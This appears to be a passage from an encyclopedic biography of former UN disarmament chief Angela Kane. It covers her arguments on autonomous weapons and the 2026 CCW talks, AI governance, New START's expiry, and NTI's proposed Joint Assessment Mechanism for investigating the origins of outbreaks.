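After leaving the UN, Kane made her fullest written case in a 2016 essay in PassBlue's *Autonomous Weapons*. She began by reassuring readers that killer robots did not yet exist, and she praised the use of AI in health care and in search and rescue. She also conceded that one argument for AI in battle, that it could reduce human error, was "hard to refute".

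She still objected that sparing the attacker's soldiers does little for the people under attack and could make leaders readier to use force. She also warned that extremist groups could obtain the technology, since anyone can order a drone online and cheaply fit it with explosives. If a machine planned and carried out an attack on people, she thought it unclear whether the manufacturer, the developer or the supervising officer would be held responsible. Because the same AI has civilian and military uses, she wanted companies to take part in any talks. She thought the industry was ahead of governments in dealing with the ethics.

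The first two objections apply equally to remotely piloted drones, as Kane partly acknowledged, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Her objection about accountability and her moral claim that people should never leave decisions over life and death to machines fit autonomous weapons best.

Her demand was milder than in 2014. She noted that negotiations on a ban had not begun and asked for "some precautionary measures" as soon as possible. She wrote that if states could not stop an arms race, they should at least build on humanitarian principles.

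### Whether existing law is enough

Critics of a ban reply that those principles are already law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. At the 2013 debate the United Kingdom, the only state to openly oppose a moratorium or a ban, said that existing rules were sufficient. The British campaign group Article 36, in *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" because Britain had held no public or parliamentary debate. That complaint about procedure was fair but did not address the legal argument.

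Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, made the argument more carefully in 2018 in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She reasoned that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes moral judgement, which machines lack. The law therefore already forbids leaving that decision to an unpredictable system, she argued, and no sensible commander would want to. But she thought well-designed automation under human control could help soldiers obey the law, and a ban might deprive them of it. She also pointed out that states could not agree on which capabilities worried them.

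In 2020 Kane stressed Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances (VCDNP's *Angela Kane on AI* (2020) summarises her remarks). The campaign group takes its name from this article. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States conducts reviews under its own policy. Kane added that not every country developing autonomous weapons would accept efforts to regulate them. She called the Geneva talks useful but inadequate. They had produced eleven guiding principles, but only to guide further discussion.

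McKendrick's argument is strongest for states that, in her words, "develop weapons responsibly". If the law already forbids unpredictable weapons, those states would lose little by saying so in a treaty, which would give everyone a clearer standard for judging other states. Her objection about definitions is harder to answer. As a partial solution, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the others. This would still allow a warship's missile defences, but states would have to agree on what counts as predictable.

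The claim that a ban is premature has weakened with time. In 2016 some governments would not discuss a definition because the weapons did not exist. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists now say armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in some conflict zones, though not widely.

### The consensus rule and the missing states

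By 2022 Kane thought the world was further from a treaty than when Heyns had visited her. She blamed the 2016 decision by the CCW's members to hand the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. Diplomats had previously met informally in Geneva to exchange ideas and papers, but the new group had to adopt its reports by consensus, so any state could block a report over a single word. After six years, she said, the group had not even agreed on a definition. She also noticed that military and commercial interest in the weapons had grown at about the same time.

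That interest probably matters more than the consensus rule. The CCW had always worked by consensus, and its member states had agreed to start the talks under that rule. It became a serious obstacle once there were texts to adopt and powerful states opposed them.

States could instead negotiate in the General Assembly, which decides by vote and had backed the nuclear ban treaty, or in a separate conference, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But Kane saw that the countries that make and sell autonomous weapons could stay out, a problem she called a Gordian knot and did not know how to solve. Supporters of a treaty would have the moral high ground, but in her view, "if it is not effective, there is no point in having it".

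She nevertheless took hope from the example of landmines, which she had been in charge of clearing on peacekeeping missions. The United States at first resisted a ban because mines were cheap and effective. She estimated that opinion turned against them within perhaps 15 to 18 years, and she thought the same could happen with autonomous weapons. Counting from 2013, that would mean a ban between 2028 and 2031.

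The mine treaty has the flaw she feared, since the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Even so, more than 160 states gave up anti-personnel mines under it, and the United States hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. Her own example suggests that a treaty without the main producers can be worth having, partly because it binds potential buyers.

The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Mines were banned only after they had maimed civilians for decades, and a pre-emptive ban is meant to prevent such harm. Kane expected public opposition to grow, and in 2020 she had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of adults in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. But the examples she gave in 2022, from Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, mostly involved weapons with human operators, and people may not object to autonomy itself until they see what it does. The mine ban has also proved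 reversible. Since late 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have left the treaty because they think they may need mines to defend themselves.

The history of mines also suggests a partial solution that Kane did not mention. A weak agreement that includes the main producers can coexist with a strong one that does not. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed on modest restrictions, which bind the United States, Russia and China. Governments that found them too weak negotiated the full ban outside the CCW the following year.

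### The November 2026 conference

The talks faced their most important test at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a legally binding treaty by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching talks on a treaty. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Kane had counted only 30 states opposed to the weapons in 2020, but the two figures are not directly comparable because some of the 98 want rules rather than a complete ban. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

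Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works with Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The majority first proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text contained neither.

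States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding. Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's old post, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

Kane had described this problem four years earlier, when she said that disagreement over one word could stop a text. She was a little too pessimistic, because the CCW's members now have a deadline and the task of producing some kind of agreement, and they had neither in 2022. But Russia and the United States can each still block an agreement.

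Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the obvious place, and the subject is no longer too small for it. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour and four against, and states held consultations in New York in May 2025. No single state could veto treaty negotiations in the Assembly, but it has not opened any. If it did, supporters would face Kane's question about what a treaty would be worth if the producers of these weapons did not join.

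### AI beyond weapons

From about 2022 Kane also spoke more broadly about AI. In April 2022, she and Wendell Wallach, the ethicist who hosted the podcast, published an article on how AI was already disrupting geopolitics (Carnegie Council, *TechCrunch*, 2022). In the podcast she said she was worried that advanced AI needs so much data and computing power that only the United States, China, the European Union and perhaps Russia benefit from it. Poorer countries had told her that they had come too late and could not catch up.

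Kane wanted international rules that would spread the benefits of AI more widely. She pointed out that states had long ago set common standards for post, telecommunications and civil aviation, but had none for AI. The comparison is limited because even rival states gain from common rules for letters and aircraft, which have to cross borders, while a country with a lead in computing power has less to gain from sharing it. Kane knew from her work on the UN's website rules how hard it would be to reach agreement.

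Kane preferred to start with the European Union, which already had a strict data protection law. She hoped it would find partners, including in the global South, and then bring its ideas to the UN. She had been a reserve member of an EU expert group that wrote ethical guidelines and policy advice on AI, though she remembered it as having begun work on regulations in 2018. The EU adopted binding rules in its 2024 AI Act, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Europe's example offers little help with autonomous weapons.

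Kane thought the UN Secretary-General should have his new technology envoy sound out governments and then ask for a General Assembly debate. In her view, an earlier panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma had produced little that was concrete. In August 2025 the Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but both leave out military uses.

She also came to expect less of companies. In 2016 she praised the industry for creating its own ethical safeguards. In an undated interview with the Macau institute of the United Nations University (UNU), she said that voluntary commitments by private actors were not enough, according to UNU. She also warned that industries and data from the global North were driving AI's development while the South had too little say.

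Kane discussed AI and nuclear weapons in an interview, probably in late 2023, for *Disarmament in Times of War*, from the German political foundation FES. She listed the use of AI in nuclear weapons among the problems that needed international agreement, and warned that cyberattacks could compromise nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order launches. These dangers are separate, because better security can reduce the risk of a break-in but does not settle how far leaders should rely on AI when they have minutes to judge whether an attack is real. Kane did not propose a rule for such reliance. She said these problems needed discussion and cooperation among states, because technology had outpaced their ability to update old treaties.

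## Vienna, teaching, and nuclear and biological risks since 2015

Kane settled in Vienna after leaving the UN, and in October 2015 she joined the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) as a senior fellow. The center is a non-governmental institute that trains diplomats, publishes research and holds meetings of experts and officials. Many diplomats who deal with nuclear questions work nearby because the International Atomic Energy Agency and the test-ban treaty organisation have their headquarters in Vienna. The center's 30th short course on non-proliferation and disarmament, in autumn 2025, trained 24 people from 23 countries, according to VCDNP.

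Kane's own work there seems to be mainly commentaries, talks and panel discussions, often with other organisations. In June 2022, for example, she presented a plan for investigating disease outbreaks to about 100 people at a meeting that the center held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2022).

### Teaching

By 2016 Kane was teaching disarmament at Sciences Po's Paris School of International Affairs, according to her profile at the European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security experts. She is also a professorial lecturer at the Diplomatic Academy of Vienna.

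Kane has been a visiting professor at Schwarzman College, which runs a one-year master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She spent a month there around the start of 2020 as lead teacher of a module on leadership in international organisations. According to VCDNP, students learned how to work with governments and the mandates they set, how to handle conflicting demands, and what to do when superiors resist new ideas.

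### Councils and expert groups

Kane joined the Council of the United Nations University in 2016 and became its chair in May 2019, according to VCDNP's *Angela Kane Elected Chair of the Council of the United Nations University* (2019). The Council sets the university's policies and approves its work programme and budget every two years. Kane had earlier headed the UN's management department, where she needed governments to approve her budgets. United Nations University (2022) thanked her as outgoing chair in May 2022, but a biographical note published with one of her articles in February 2026 still describes her as chair.

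Kane's work with the Group of Eminent Persons at the test-ban treaty organisation was closer to her old job. The group's members, mostly former politicians and diplomats, have pressed governments since 2013 to bring the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. Kane reaffirmed the group's commitment to this goal in her *Speech at CTBT Ministerial Meeting on behalf of the GEM* (2016), and she helped deliver the statement of the CTBTO Group of Eminent Persons (2021) at a later conference.

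In May 2020, after reports that American officials had discussed a demonstration nuclear explosion, Kane and 14 other members warned in a statement published by the CTBTO (2020) that a test would break the worldwide moratorium. Ahmet Üzümcü, whose leadership of the OPCW she had criticised three years earlier, also signed. The United States did not carry out the test, but there is no evidence that the statement influenced the decision.

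The group has not brought the treaty closer to taking effect. In a comment for the European Leadership Network on the treaty's 25th anniversary, Kane regretted that there was little to celebrate. At the time, eight of the 44 states had not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, raising the number to nine.

Japan has appointed Kane to two expert groups on nuclear disarmament. The first presented recommendations in 2018 on bridging the divide between nuclear-armed states and supporters of a ban. In 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida appointed her to the second, the International Group of Eminent Persons for a World without Nuclear Weapons. According to the Embassy of Japan in Brazil, it has 15 members, including Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States.

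The International Group of Eminent Persons published its recommendations in *Stepping Back from the Nuclear Precipice* (2025). It called on Russia and the United States to keep to New START's limits while negotiating a successor. It asked China, France and the United Kingdom to discuss what each means by minimum deterrence, roughly the smallest arsenal that would still deter an attack. It also wanted nuclear-armed states to ensure effective human oversight of every decision about nuclear weapons and to share their assessments of the risks of AI in command systems. These proposals are more specific than anything Kane said about AI and nuclear weapons in her FES interview.

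Japan submitted the document to the states preparing the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Government of Japan's *Recommendations from the International Group of Eminent Persons* (2025). The members took part in a personal capacity, so the document does not commit any government. The group also held an event on the conference's first day, 27 April 2026, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference I* (2026) records. New START had expired by then without a successor.

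Kane is vice president of the International Institute for Peace in Vienna and has chaired a World Economic Forum council on weapons of mass destruction. Her honours include Germany's Order of Merit, a high Austrian decoration and an honorary doctorate from the Middlebury Institute in California.

### Disarmament and the nuclear ban

In the FES interview, Kane defined disarmament narrowly, as the total elimination of weapons of mass destruction, and used "regulation" for limits on conventional arms. She based this distinction on the UN's first resolution, in 1946, which set out to eliminate atomic weapons and other arms "adaptable to mass destruction". In her reading, the founding members did not see nuclear weapons as something to limit or manage.

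The definition explains why smaller arsenals do not satisfy her, but it doesn't match the history well. Most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow since the 1970s limited the weapons without abolishing them, and Kane strongly defends those limits. Her list of disarmament achievements also includes treaties on landmines and blinding lasers, which are conventional arms. She counts chemical and biological weapons as eliminated, although the treaties only outlawed them. Syria kept a hidden stock of chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them.

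The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons is closer to what Kane means by disarmament. She concedes that it has not eliminated a single weapon and that nuclear-armed states dismiss it for that reason, but she values it as "a powerful signal" that half of the UN's members want their voice heard.

She was stricter about autonomous weapons in 2022, when she said there was no point in having an ineffective treaty. By that standard, the nuclear ban is worthwhile only if the signal eventually changes what nuclear-armed states and their allies do. So far it has not, as no nuclear-armed state has joined, and Germany and other NATO members stay out because they rely on American nuclear protection. Supporters are still trying to build pressure. In September 2026, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which gave up nuclear weapons, argued for disarmament at the UN with the Marshall Islands and Kiribati, where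 nuclear tests did lasting harm. Governments were then preparing for the treaty's first review conference, according to *At the UN* (2026) by ICAN, the main campaign for the ban.

### New START and Europe

Kane also said in the FES interview that arms control talks between the United States and Russia, which hold 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, had broken down completely. Their last arms control treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

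Kane responded that month with a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The International Institute for Peace republished it in *Europe Shows a Stronger Defense Cohesion* (Kane, 2026). She argued that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges had mattered as much as its limits. Its end was no surprise, because the two sides had extended it in 2021 and could not do so again. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but did not take it up. He later promised a better agreement, but Kane saw none in sight. She wrote that arms control talks are technical and often take years, so the quick deals that Trump's administration prefers are unlikely to work. She expected the lack of restraints to lead to more weapons and a new arms race.

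She then asked why European governments had said so little, although they had benefited greatly from the treaties. She answered that Europe could no longer rely on Washington to protect its interests. Trump had repeatedly dismissed NATO and sidelined the Europeans in negotiations over Ukraine. Europe had responded by spending more on defence, but Kane also wanted it to make concrete arms control proposals to replace New START and the nuclear treaties that had ended before it.

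Kane suggested that France and the United Kingdom could start in the regular talks among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, which Britain was chairing that year. She said they should draw up talking points and leave out demands they knew others would reject, such as bringing China to the negotiating table. She wanted them to start before the NPT conference that spring, where she expected states without nuclear weapons to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their promise to negotiate. She acknowledged that a new treaty would take trust and diplomatic skill that governments did not yet have.

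Others thought the loss was less serious in the short term. The European Policy Centre's *The end of New START* (2026) cautioned against overstating the immediate military consequences, because both countries could keep their arsenals in balance without the treaty. Kane warned that its end exposed Europe to sudden attack, but Europe was already exposed to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) identified a more plausible danger, that the expiry could make America's promise to protect its allies even less credible.

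Putin's offer was also a weaker basis for talks than Kane suggested. Europeans worried it was a ploy to divide the West, according to the European Leadership Network's *Europe and the end of New START*. The offer covered only the numerical limits. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so accepting it would not have restored the verification Kane considered so important. Still, another year of restraint might have given the two sides time to negotiate.

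Including China in arms control is a harder problem. Brussels Signal's *New START is dead* (2026) argued that two-sided treaties suited the divided world of the 1970s and that a new one would be a mistake, and it named experts at the VCDNP among those who wanted one. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explained that plans for a successor to New START had failed partly because the United States insisted on including China, while Russia wanted France and Britain in future negotiations.

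Kane's plan avoids the American demand but not the Russian one. If France and Britain press for limits on other countries' weapons, Russia can ask for limits on French and British weapons. The Japanese group's proposal for talks on minimum deterrence might help, because France, Britain and China could discuss their arsenals without first agreeing to a ceiling.

### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

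In 2021 Kane became a distinguished fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. She later became a senior adviser to its biology team. Her main project at NTI has been the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM), a proposed international team that would find out whether an outbreak of unknown origin was natural, accidental or deliberate.

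No existing body has clear responsibility for such cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) investigates natural outbreaks, but it needs the trust of its member states and could lose it by looking into a possible laboratory accident or attack. The Secretary-General can investigate suspected biological weapons under the same authority as in Syria, but only if a state formally alleges that someone has used them. Kane and Jaime Yassif, who headed NTI's biology programme, wrote in *A Better Way to Detect the Origins of a Pandemic* (2022) that this condition ruled out an investigation of Covid-19, because the dispute was over whether the virus had emerged naturally or escaped by accident.

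Kane and Yassif also noted that no state had ever lodged a complaint with the Security Council under the treaty banning biological weapons. Russia lodged one a few months later, accusing the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council declined to investigate.

NTI's white paper *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* proposes a small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office to monitor health data and public sources such as satellite images, scientific papers and financial transactions. The team would include a WHO liaison officer and could call on experts from many countries. The Secretary-General could order an assessment when the origin of a serious outbreak was unclear. NTI's project page sets a goal of launching an assessment within 48 hours, but according to the white paper, getting a team safely into the field would take weeks or longer. As in Syria, the team would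 be asked to establish the facts, and the white paper's sample questions do not include who was responsible.

In *Identifying Outbreak Origins*, Korol applies the proposal to a fictional virus called Akhmeta, which spreads from cattle to people in a country called Andoriban. Without the JAM, the WHO declares an international emergency only after 75 days. Investigators eventually discover that the virus came from a secret weapons programme in Manria, an old enemy that had hacked Andoriban's disease databases to hide the evidence. The pandemic kills 120 million people in 20 months.

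With the JAM, the permanent team might detect a threat from Manria before Andoriban raises the alarm. Scientists sequence the virus and find possible signs of tampering, so the Secretary-General sends inspectors to the suspected laboratory, and they find it is a weapons facility. A member state then uses their evidence to make a formal allegation, which allows the Secretary-General to open a weapons investigation. If the evidence had pointed to a natural origin, the WHO would have taken the case back.

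Korol does not explain why Manria would let the inspectors in after hacking databases to hide what it had done. The claim that knowing the origin sooner would speed up vaccines is also doubtful, because developers mainly need the virus's genetic sequence. They produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year even though the virus's origin remained in dispute. Deterring attackers and preventing another accident are better reasons to investigate.

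The plan has a gap in how it handles accidents. According to Kane and Yassif, in the 2020 exercise that gave NTI the idea, a virus escaped accidentally from a laboratory doing illegal weapons research. The white paper sets no procedure for what should follow such a finding and leaves the decision to the Secretary-General.

One objection to the JAM is that it would duplicate the WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, which met 52 times before issuing its Covid-19 report in June 2025, according to WHO. NTI replies, correctly, that the group only advises and has no operational capacity. But the main obstacle was a lack of information rather than a shortage of investigators. China did not provide much of what the group had requested, and it could have refused another UN team too.

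State consent is therefore the strongest objection. When an international panel proposed in 2021 that the WHO should have guaranteed access to outbreaks, the political scientist Sophie Harman doubted that states would accept visits they had not approved (Medical Xpress, 2021). The same doubt applies to the JAM. Kane and Yassif call the source country's cooperation a "core challenge", and the white paper still lists incentives to cooperate as an open question.

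Kane's experience in Syria supports the objection. Her advance party waited five weeks in Cyprus, and the Syrian government opened Ghouta to inspectors only as talk of American air strikes grew. A government hiding a laboratory accident would rarely face that much pressure. The JAM could still analyse public data without anyone's consent, and this might be its most useful function. But such data would more often raise suspicions than settle them.

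The alternative is to leave the question to national governments, which have their own interests in the answer. In The Hill, Kane and Yassif argued that better scientific assessments would reduce the influence of the most polarising voices. The Trump administration has since endorsed the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. In February 2026, after the United States had left the WHO, the organisation was still asking Washington to share any intelligence it was withholding, according to The Express Tribune's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* (2026).

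In mid-2026 the JAM was still a proposal, and NTI was seeking support from governments. NTI would prefer the Secretary-General to create it on his own authority, without a General Assembly vote. But permanent staff cost money, and member states control the UN's budget. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

Broad support for the JAM looks unlikely for now. In September 2026, objections from the United States and the European Union kept UN members from endorsing a declaration on future pandemics (CIDRAP, *US, EU object to UN declaration on future pandemics*). The next month, a Russian laboratory worker's death from severe pneumonia tested the WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks (Patnaik, 2026, *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia*). One death would hardly justify activating the JAM, but its permanent team could have followed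 the case from the start.

### UN reform and recent activity

Kane has also called for changes to the UN. At a webinar in March 2021, she drew particular attention to the privileges of the Security Council's five permanent members, according to VCDNP's *The Role of the United Nations in Times of Geopolitical Change* (2021). She wanted the Secretariat and member states to be ready for reform, and she asked the UN to involve civil society and young people more in diplomacy. She regretted the loss of the cooperative spirit that followed the Cold War.

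Any permanent member can block an attempt to remove the veto, because all five must ratify amendments to the UN Charter. Giving civil society and young people a larger role is much easier, but it would not end a deadlock in the Council.

Asked in the later FES interview whether the UN was losing room to act, Kane said she thought its mediation now focused more on humanitarian and development problems than on political ones, citing the deal on Ukrainian grain exports. She said the Secretary-General had not been very visible in Moscow or Kyiv. But she thought people overlooked the UN's longer-term work on climate change, water and AI.

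She discussed the UN's role in security again on a podcast in January 2025, a year before her New START commentary. Young Professionals in Foreign Policy's *The UN and the Nuclear Threat* (2026) announced an online conversation with her for 29 September 2026 about her UN career, nuclear disarmament and how to enter international affairs.
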